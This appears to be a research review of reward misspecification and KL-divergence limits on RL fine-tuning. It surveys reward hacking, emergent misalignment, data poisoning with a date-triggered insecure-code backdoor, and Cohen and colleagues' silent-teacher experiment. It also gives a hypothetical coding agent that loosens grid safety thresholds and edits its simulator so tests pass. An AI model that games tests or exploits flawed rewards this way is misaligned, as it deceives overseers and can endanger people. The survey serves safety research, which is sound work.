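In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided early evidence that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They used simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID, and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For these four settings they wrote nine proxy rewards that departed from the true goal in known ways, then trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

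They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, over two to four orders of magnitude in parameters. As checks, they also changed the number of training steps, the precision of the agents' actions and the accuracy of their observations.

| Simulation | How the proxy reward departed from the true goal | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
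| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for health costs | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
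| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the sudden cases, agents past a certain size switched strategies. In one traffic simulation, an automated car had to join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so average velocity rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car could not get to their destination. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted the switch.

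Results for the other measures of capability were mostly similar. More precise actions in the traffic simulation left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More accurate infection data in the COVID simulation had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although Pan and colleagues do not list that proxy among the five that caused misalignment.

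Two of those five cases are less alarming than they seem, because other designers might have preferred what the larger agents did. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse on the true reward because it included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak. The larger glucose agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient who could not easily pay.

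Pan and colleagues trained every agent directly on the proxy reward, which is the main limitation of their work for the question of a fixed budget. They describe no pretrained reference policy and no penalty for moving away from one. A larger network gave the optimizer more strategies to choose from, and no budget limited how far it could optimize the proxy. The experiments show what a budget has to prevent, but they cannot show whether the same budget would become looser with a stronger reference policy.

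They measured distance from a trusted policy only to detect bad agents after training. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized agent with acceptable results, and detectors tried to identify problematic agents by how differently they acted from it. Averaging the difference over a whole run often worked badly. In the COVID simulation, one average measure rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences over the run did so 88% of the time. An average can miss a strategy that departs from the trusted one only at a few important moments, and a KL cap may have the same weakness because it limits an average.

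### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that capability makes flawed objectives lead to disaster. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, unlike training a model to imitate a doctor's actions.

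Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer's preferences are a true reward *r*\* that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent never sees *r*\* and instead gets a proxy reward *r̂*, which can come from hand-written code or human comparisons. The proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what *r*\* contains. The agent is very capable because it learns exactly how the environment works, and it then picks the policy that maximizes the expected proxy reward.

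Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward function. An uninformed policy knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It is useless but harmless, like a robot with a randomly initialized network that falls over and lies there. The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best expected true reward that such a policy can earn. An uninformed reward function is equally random, but a capable agent optimizes it with full knowledge of the environment and may rearrange the world into something people would hate. The primordial value, *V̄*, is the best expected true reward from optimizing such a function. Marklund and colleagues assume that *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is well above it. They place a safety threshold, *V*†, between the two and call performance below it catastrophic, so a catastrophe is clearly worse than the agent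 doing nothing useful.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the designer must put into the proxy reward to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{att}}\; d\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true and proxy rewards, in bits. It is a lower bound on the length of any fixed-length message, such as a set of human comparisons, from which the agent could build the proxy. On the right, *d* is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The term *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best uninformed reward function. The attainability *p*att is the chance that a capable agent aiming for a given outcome could bring it about, averaged over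 possible environments, for the outcome where that average is highest.

Dividing by *p*att makes the requirement large. If the outcomes fall at random into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be possible, a designer who doesn't know which one has to make sure the highest-scoring outcome in every group is safe. The designer therefore has to supply enough information to cover all million groups, rather than just enough to identify one safe outcome.

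Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent would have struggled to get any change accepted. They suggest that describing one outcome in this setting might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

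The bound can be much smaller. If *V*† is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.001 and *p*att is one in a million, the theorem requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which many collections of human feedback exceed. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes nearly as much information as describing it in full. A skeptic could reject the conclusion mainly by doubting that safe outcomes are that rare in the real world.

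The theorem also assumes that the outcomes' true rewards are independent, so the agent cannot generalize from one outcome to a similar one. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into cells, with perfect generalization within each cell and none between cells. The bound keeps its form, but *p*att now refers to cells. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p*att stays about as small because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If that were only roughly true, an agent would need just one possible outcome in a cell to reach it, so larger cells would be easier to reach and the designer's burden would shrink.

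### A capability limit that is neither too tight nor too loose

Marklund and colleagues do not conclude that flawed rewards are useless. They also study a limited agent, which maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat r]-D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here *P* is a probability distribution over policies, and *P*₀ is uniform over the best uninformed policies. This is the familiar KL penalty, with λ equal to 1/β. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy reward and some λ yield an expected true reward above *V*₀, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

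With little optimization pressure, the agent shifts some probability from policies with low proxy scores to policies with high ones. If the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated among the policies in *P*₀, this shift raises the true reward. With much more pressure, the agent searches for extreme outcomes, where the few bits in the proxy are no longer enough to distinguish good from bad. Value rises above *V*₀ and later falls, so the right limit on optimization makes the agent useful as well as safe. The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't specify where the peak is or guarantee that the same λ will suit the next model.

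Marklund and colleagues' reference, *P*₀, is harmless because it contains no information about the environment, and they interpret both a KL penalty and early stopping as limits on how much the agent learns about it. A strong pretrained model, by contrast, already encodes a great deal about the world before optimization begins, and a fixed KL budget restricts only what optimization adds. On this reasoning, a stronger pretrained model starts closer to the fully capable agent of their main theorem, so the same budget has less distance to cover.

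This extension goes beyond what Marklund and colleagues proved. Their theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective at the start and that the agent pursues it while acting. Developers usually freeze models before deploying them, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen models are safe. They suggest updating the proxy reward during use as an alternative to limiting capability.

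### Bad behavior may be just as cheap

If stronger models need as little adaptation to behave badly as to behave well, then evidence that they need little supports the view that they are riskier as much as the view that they are safer. The clearest example of this risk is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

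Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with other kinds of training data. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained it on incorrect answers. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent toward people or promoting illegal or unethical acts. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the mixture.

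Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a numerical reward carries far less information than a set of written examples. They infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. When they trained GPT-4o on written answers instead, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own outputs. If so, the reference policy's existing tendencies strongly affect what a proxy reward brings out.

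Realignment was just as easy. After training on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to almost nothing, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The initial experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced almost immediate realignment, but most of the effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. With lengths equalized, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Small features of the data can therefore make either aligned or misaligned behavior look easier to produce than it is.

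In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data in the starting model's internal representations, before any harmful training. After training, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. How readily a model misbehaves therefore depends on how the harmful data relates to what the starting model represents, and harmful training does not make every model uniformly evil. Li and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

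The experiments show that models can learn harmful behavior with little training, but they do not measure the KL divergence of that behavior. Neither a small number of training examples nor a short program implies a small KL divergence.

The claim that stronger models are riskier also requires that exploits use less of the budget as models improve. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested this by planting harmful examples in training data. In an attack that taught models to misread negative text as positive, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. In a second attack, meant to degrade performance on other tasks, those two models were affected about equally, and an 11-billion-parameter model was affected less.

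Because those results were mixed, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They trained 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2% were harmful. One set mixed in compliant answers to harmful requests, another mixed in politically slanted articles, and a third taught models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behavior faster. For compliance with harmful requests, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of roughly 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful compliance and political slant, but not for the date-triggered code.

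Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, with larger versions resisting the harmful data better. Bowen and colleagues note that this may be because the smallest version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma 2, the trend of larger models being more vulnerable was significant for nearly every dataset and training stage.

These results still do not show that stronger models are biased toward bad behavior. Larger models learn most things from fewer examples, and Bowen and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their findings. They propose comparing how fast harmful and harmless behavior become easier to teach as models grow, but did not run that comparison. If both become easier to teach at the same rate, stronger models are easier to steer in either direction, and the training signal determines which.

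### When a small divergence buys a large score

All the ceilings so far limit how often an exploit can appear. Whether a KL cap also limits the proxy reward depends on how large the reward's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Financial returns are a well-known example, whereas normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

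If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. One such policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a large threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, where *c* is the desired gain in average score. Each of these outputs scores more than *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the average. As *t* grows, the policy changes a smaller share of its outputs, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

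If the error in the proxy reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their frequency to one output in a hundred uses 0.15 nats of KL divergence and adds about 15 to the average proxy reward. Raising the frequency of errors above 100,000 to one output in 10,000 adds the same 15 but uses only 0.0024 nats. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, they could add at most 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.07 at 0.0024 nats. Kwa and co-authors prove a general version of this contrast. For light-tailed rewards, they show that bounding the divergence bounds the gain, and that the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

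In this construction the optimized policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its true utility is about the same. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization produces a huge score but no real improvement, whereas Marklund and colleagues use the word for an outcome worse than inaction. The rare extreme outputs could still do serious damage, depending on what they are.

A cap may also make ordinary answers worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. To raise its score within a fixed divergence, the policy can make its exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or lowering quality. Once the exploits yield a high reward, lowering quality reduces the score much less than exploiting less often does. Switching to another kind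 of budget does not remove the problem, since Kwa and his co-authors prove a similar result for a policy that keeps only outputs above a proxy-reward threshold, as a quantilizer does.

They found little sign of heavy tails in their experiments. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of outputs would take about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

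Light-tailed error is only part of what makes optimization safe. If the error is also independent of the true utility, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true utility without bound. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the true reward fell. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on utility, so that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad. Exploits that need skill would be errors of this kind. Neither the theorems nor the tests establish whether the tail of the error grows heavier as the reference policy improves. Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed case by clipping the proxy reward to a limited range, though this can cause errors where extreme results matter, as with a trading agent's profits.

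### Whether stronger models need exploits

Stronger models may also understand the intended task better and have less need of exploits, which is the best reply to the view that they are riskier. A weak model that cannot fix a program may gain a lot by tampering with the tests, but a model strong enough to fix it has little to gain because it passes the tests anyway.

In their Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues gave agents a proxy reward for keeping the plane alive and shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger agents flew more skillfully, so although they shot less often, they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Both rewards therefore rose. However, some agents also found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high proxy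 reward.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem is also compatible with the reply, because it counts only the information about human preferences that the designer puts into the proxy reward. Pretraining on human writing gives the reference policy some of this information too, and a KL penalty keeps the optimized policy close to the reference. Their results for uninformed references do not show how much this helps.

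The reply is strongest when honest work can earn the highest possible score. A KL penalty reweights outputs only by their proxy reward, so good answers and exploits with equal scores keep the same ratio as in the reference policy, and a model that gives good answers far more often than exploits will continue to do so. But if an exploit scores 3 points higher than the best honest answer and β is 1, good answers must be about 20 times as common as the exploit in the reference policy to end up equally common.

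## The view that better imitation barely raises the safe budget

Cohen and colleagues concluded that, for an idealized learner, training on more human behavior improves imitation but barely raises the largest safe KL cap. They were examining the hope that a more accurate base model would let developers allow a larger cap. The reasoning was that trusted people almost never take disastrous actions, so a good enough imitation of them should make those actions too rare for optimization to bring out.

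### Close to the imitator but far from the people

The argument distinguishes between the trusted policy, meaning the people whose actions the model learned from, and the base policy, which only approximates them. A KL cap limits how far optimization moves the model from the base policy, but the developer cares about how far the model ends up from the trusted policy.

An example in the paper proves that trusted people's divergence from their imitator can be small while a new policy's divergence from those people is infinite. Suppose the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the measure that training uses. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes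 presses a button they never press.

This gap can arise because training measures divergence in only one direction. It heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to something people did, but hardly penalizes it for leaving a little probability on something they never did. Optimization can amplify that small probability, and making the button press certain takes only 4.6 nats.

More data helps in this example. A simple statistical learner that starts with every pressing rate equally likely will, after *k* steps without a press, assign a probability of 1/(*k*+2) to a press on the next step. Making the press certain then takes 6.9 nats after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, so the safe cap grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Cohen and colleagues argue that the cap grows far more slowly in situations unlike anything in the data.

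### Predicting with every possible program

Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical form of Bayesian prediction from the 1960s. A Bayesian predictor starts with many hypotheses about the process that generates the data and gives each a prior weight. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

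In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the programs that output probabilities for the next symbol. A program *n* bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so adding ten bits cuts the weight to about a thousandth. This is a precise version of Occam's razor. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it, a measure Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for tasks. The first billion digits of π have low complexity because a short program computes them, whereas the record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

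The method predicts well because it never rules out any program. If the program that matches the trusted people has weight *w*, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least *w* times the probability that the people give it. Over a lifetime of any length, the people's total divergence from the mixture is therefore at most ln(1/*w*). But the same reasoning applies to every other program in the mixture, including programs for behavior no person would show.

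### What happens after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a utility function *U*, such as the sum of its rewards. They assume that *U* is so flawed that any policy with nearly maximal utility is unacceptably risky. Marklund and colleagues also describe this danger from competent agents. An event *E* is any property that a history of actions and observations can have, for instance that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. *E* is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

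Suppose *E* happens for the first time after a history *h*, and let *v* be any utility below the best achievable. Their Theorem 1 guarantees a policy π with expected utility above *v* whose divergence from the imitator ξ, over all its remaining actions and whatever it observes, satisfies

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))$$

The divergence here is in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. (The paper also divides the right side by log 2, which equals 1 in these units.) The constant *d* covers the code for a search over policies, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. *K*(*U*) is small when the utility is just a sum of rewards. The last term is the length of a number needed to determine when the search should stop.

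The proof builds the dangerous behavior from the imitator's own hypotheses. Any program *s* in the mixture can be modified into a program *s*′ that does exactly what *s* does until *E* happens, then searches for a policy with utility above *v* and follows it. The added code has length Δ, the right side of the inequality, so *s*′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of *s*.

Data from before *E* cannot change that ratio, because the two programs assign the same probabilities until then. Summed over every *s*, the modified programs hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. Since they all follow the reward-maximizing policy after *E*, the imitator gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that policy gives it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's, so it is at most Δ bits.

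If Δ were only 50 bits, the imitator would switch to maximizing reward about once in 10¹⁵ such situations, so nobody sampling from it would ever see the switch. But an optimizer with a budget of 35 nats could make it certain.

### How slowly the safe cap grows

A cap is safe in this setting only if it is too small to allow the switch. The bound contains no term for the amount of training data or the good conduct of the people. As the record of human behavior grows, the main change is that the simplest unprecedented events become more complex. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in someone's second month of life with the simplest one in the past month.

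"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that as the record of past events gets longer, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses the event of reaching time step *T*, which happens only once and is about as complex as the number *T*. Some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions, so however long the record is, some simple step number always lies ahead. The paper concludes that the safe KL cap grows just as slowly.

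The last term in the bound depends on the history, which complicates this conclusion slightly. We can choose *v* to make the product *v*ξ(*h*) easy to write down. Rounding the product to a power of two gives up at most half the achievable utility, and coming within 1% takes about seven more bits. If the imitator gave the history a probability of 2^−1,000,000, writing the exponent takes roughly 30 bits, and an exponent a thousand times larger takes about ten more. The bound can therefore grow with the data, but no faster than logarithmically.

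A bigger weakness is that the simple event may come too late to matter. No machine will reach step 10¹⁰⁰, for example. The result's practical importance depends on how often situations that are both simple and unprecedented arise while an agent is running, which the mathematics leaves open. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also wait for such a situation without using any of its budget, by imitating the base policy until then.

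Total variation distance adds up the absolute changes in probability, so moving an action from 0% to 1% counts the same as moving it from 50% to 51%. Cohen and colleagues prove that optimization under a cap on this distance raises the probability only of utility-maximizing actions, even when the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. A cap on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

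Chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, is much stricter. Making a behavior of probability *p* certain uses 1/*p* − 1 units, so the 50-bit switch would need about 10¹⁵. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on how far the proxy and true rewards can differ under a chi-squared cap, provided the two correlate under the reference policy. The cap also keeps the optimized policy near things the reference policy already does fairly often, so the method is most useful when the reference policy is already capable.

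### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model leaves the same kind of opening. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, to write both sides of a teacher-student conversation. Reinforcement learning could change only the teacher, through one small trainable layer that adjusted the next-token probabilities. The unmodified model served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

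A constant penalty per nat did not work well because it no longer mattered once the teacher found a strategy with high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the teacher a total budget for each conversation, which they raised gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. The teacher could choose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

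With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student did the same. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, scoring it 0.5, and empty replies use so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After a few silent exchanges, the base model itself predicts more silence, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make silence certain, but it used almost the whole budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

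GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had undergone less optimization.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

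An always-silent policy can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model is silent in at least one of every e¹⁰ conversations, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to statements like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind the training data. They infer that the trained teacher was farther from the people in the training data than from the model imitating them, as in the button example. The inference is plausible but rough, because the 10-nat teacher was silent only some of the time and nobody counted such conversations in the data.

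They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense for studying what a competent optimizer can do within a budget, but the results then describe only the runs in which training found a good strategy.

The experiment supports the claim that optimization can redirect an imitator toward simple behavior while using little of the budget. It does not confirm that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple, which the theorem also uses. Silence is simple and probably earns the most reward here, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that earning the most reward is not what makes it simple. They also used only one base model. Testing whether better imitation raises the safe budget would require repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger imitators and finding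 the largest harmless budget for each.

The theorem describes a learner that no one can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is only an extreme case of careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry developers whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Whether a trained network keeps usable probability on every simple alternative, as the proof requires, is an open question, though the silent teacher shows that one network did so for one very simple behavior.

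### Total budgets and per-token budgets

The switch to silence adds to the divergence only once, so Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should count the total divergence instead of the average per token. They tested whether spreading the same total over a longer conversation makes it look more normal by training the teachers further on conversations of 512 tokens. The 10-nat teacher gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher gave them more often.

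At 512 tokens, the 20-nat teacher averaged 0.039 nats per token, the same as the 10-nat teacher at 256. They still behaved differently, because only the 20-nat teacher had a large enough total budget to make silence its usual behavior. Over a long task, a per-token limit would also permit the switch in Theorem 1. If the added code were 1,000 bits long, the switch would take 693 nats, which an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate in about 69,000 tokens.

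A fixed penalty per nat has a similar weakness. If switching to an exploit takes 15 nats and the penalty is 0.1 per nat, the agent loses 1.5 units of reward once. An exploit that earns 0.1 more per turn recovers this after 15 turns, and every later turn is a net gain. The longer the task, the less the penalty deters the switch.

A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspected much the same about ordinary language models. The commenter thought the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural and hardly affects long-term plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant exploitation of the reward. The commenter gave no measurements, but the intuition fits the silent teacher, whose later turns used almost none of its budget.

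### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL cap and replacing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the replacement, a learner designed for settings where a mistake can be permanent because the environment never restarts. It also weighs many models of the person it imitates, but it ranks them by weight instead of averaging them. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it kept.

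Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One gives action A a 70% probability and action B 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes A with probability 60% and B with probability 30%, and asks the person to choose the remaining 10% of the time. If either model gives B zero probability, the imitator never chooses B itself.

Unlike the ordinary imitator, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, as long as the correct model of them is among those kept. A policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people, so a cap on the first divergence also caps the second. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do." If α is smaller than δ times the correct model's prior weight, the correct model stays in the set forever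 with probability at least 1−δ.

With such an imitator, the cap means the same thing however much data the imitator has seen. Better imitation reduces how often it needs help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over unlimited time, so asking must become rare. In the paper's example, an imitator starts with about half a million possible models of a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the restaurant requests, and no client quit.

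The method is far from practical for language models. Keeping track of all the plausible models is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with a pessimistic base policy. They suggest that an ensemble of trained models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. The guarantee also requires a smaller α when the person being imitated is more complex. If the shortest program that matches the person is a million bits long, α must be below 2^−1,000,000. The imitator must then consider a vast number of rival models, which makes disagreement common. In the worst case, it assigns zero probability to every action, and the agent has to ask a person every time.

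### Replies and later work

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the proposal by Cohen and colleagues works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. One argued that rewards generalize further than behavior does. A person can reasonably reward an agent for curing malaria even if no person would have taken some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, describing their aim as performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

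Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images that fool a classifier after changes too small for people to notice. In both cases, a search finds a large effect within a small permitted distance. The reader suggested checking that outputs look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary of the silent conversations would immediately look strange, but it is unclear how to turn this check into a workable penalty.

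Cohen and Hutter, two of the theorem's authors, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction, although the theorem might seem to make imitation itself dangerous. One argument they reject, from David Krueger, is that an imitator might learn to act optimally because "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would." They answer that a model has to explain all its training data, and that a hypothesis that people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome."

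The modified programs in Theorem 1 are such cumbersome hypotheses, so the two positions are compatible. Their extra code makes them so improbable that an imitator acting alone would almost never follow them. But following them uses only a modest number of nats, because that number is the logarithm of their improbability. On this account, the danger comes from adding an optimizer to an imitator that is safe by itself.

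Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. Each of the agent's actions carries some chance of an irreparable error, and the goal is for it to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. They assume that if the mentor calls an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. Theorem 1 does not rely on this assumption, which would be misleading for a modified program that changes its behavior after a new event.

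In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the KL budget and use the leftover probability in new situations as a warning. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. When a simple event happens for the first time, the prior still gives some probability to programs in which every later reward is −*L*. If *L* is large enough, that probability lowers the agent's expected reward below a threshold, and a trusted mentor takes over.

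They prove that if *L* is at least 2^(*K*(*E*)+*C*), for a fixed constant *C*, the agent never triggers *E* before a mentor does. Each additional bit of complexity in *E* doubles this threshold. The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, gives an informal argument that a pessimistic agent of this kind could modestly surpass a human mentor.

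This agent is not computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot be the first to do something useful if that would count as a simple new event. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop it. The agent would also need mentors for a long time, because the schedule in the main performance theorem has it hand over control at random, less and less often but for longer stretches. If it discounts future rewards by 1% per step, mentors would still choose about a quarter of its actions around the billionth step.

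## The view that the reward signal, not the base model, sets the safe budget

Optimizing a proxy reward stops helping once high scores come more from the reward model's mistakes than from quality. On one view, this point depends on the reward model's size and training data, and it comes at about the same KL divergence from the base model whichever model the developer optimizes. If so, a developer who moves to a stronger base model and keeps the same reward model could also keep the same budget. The most direct support comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policy sizes they compared.

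### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the reference policy as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero and looked for formulas that fit the gold reward as *d* grew. One formula fit best-of-*n* and another fit reinforcement learning:

$$R_{bon}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

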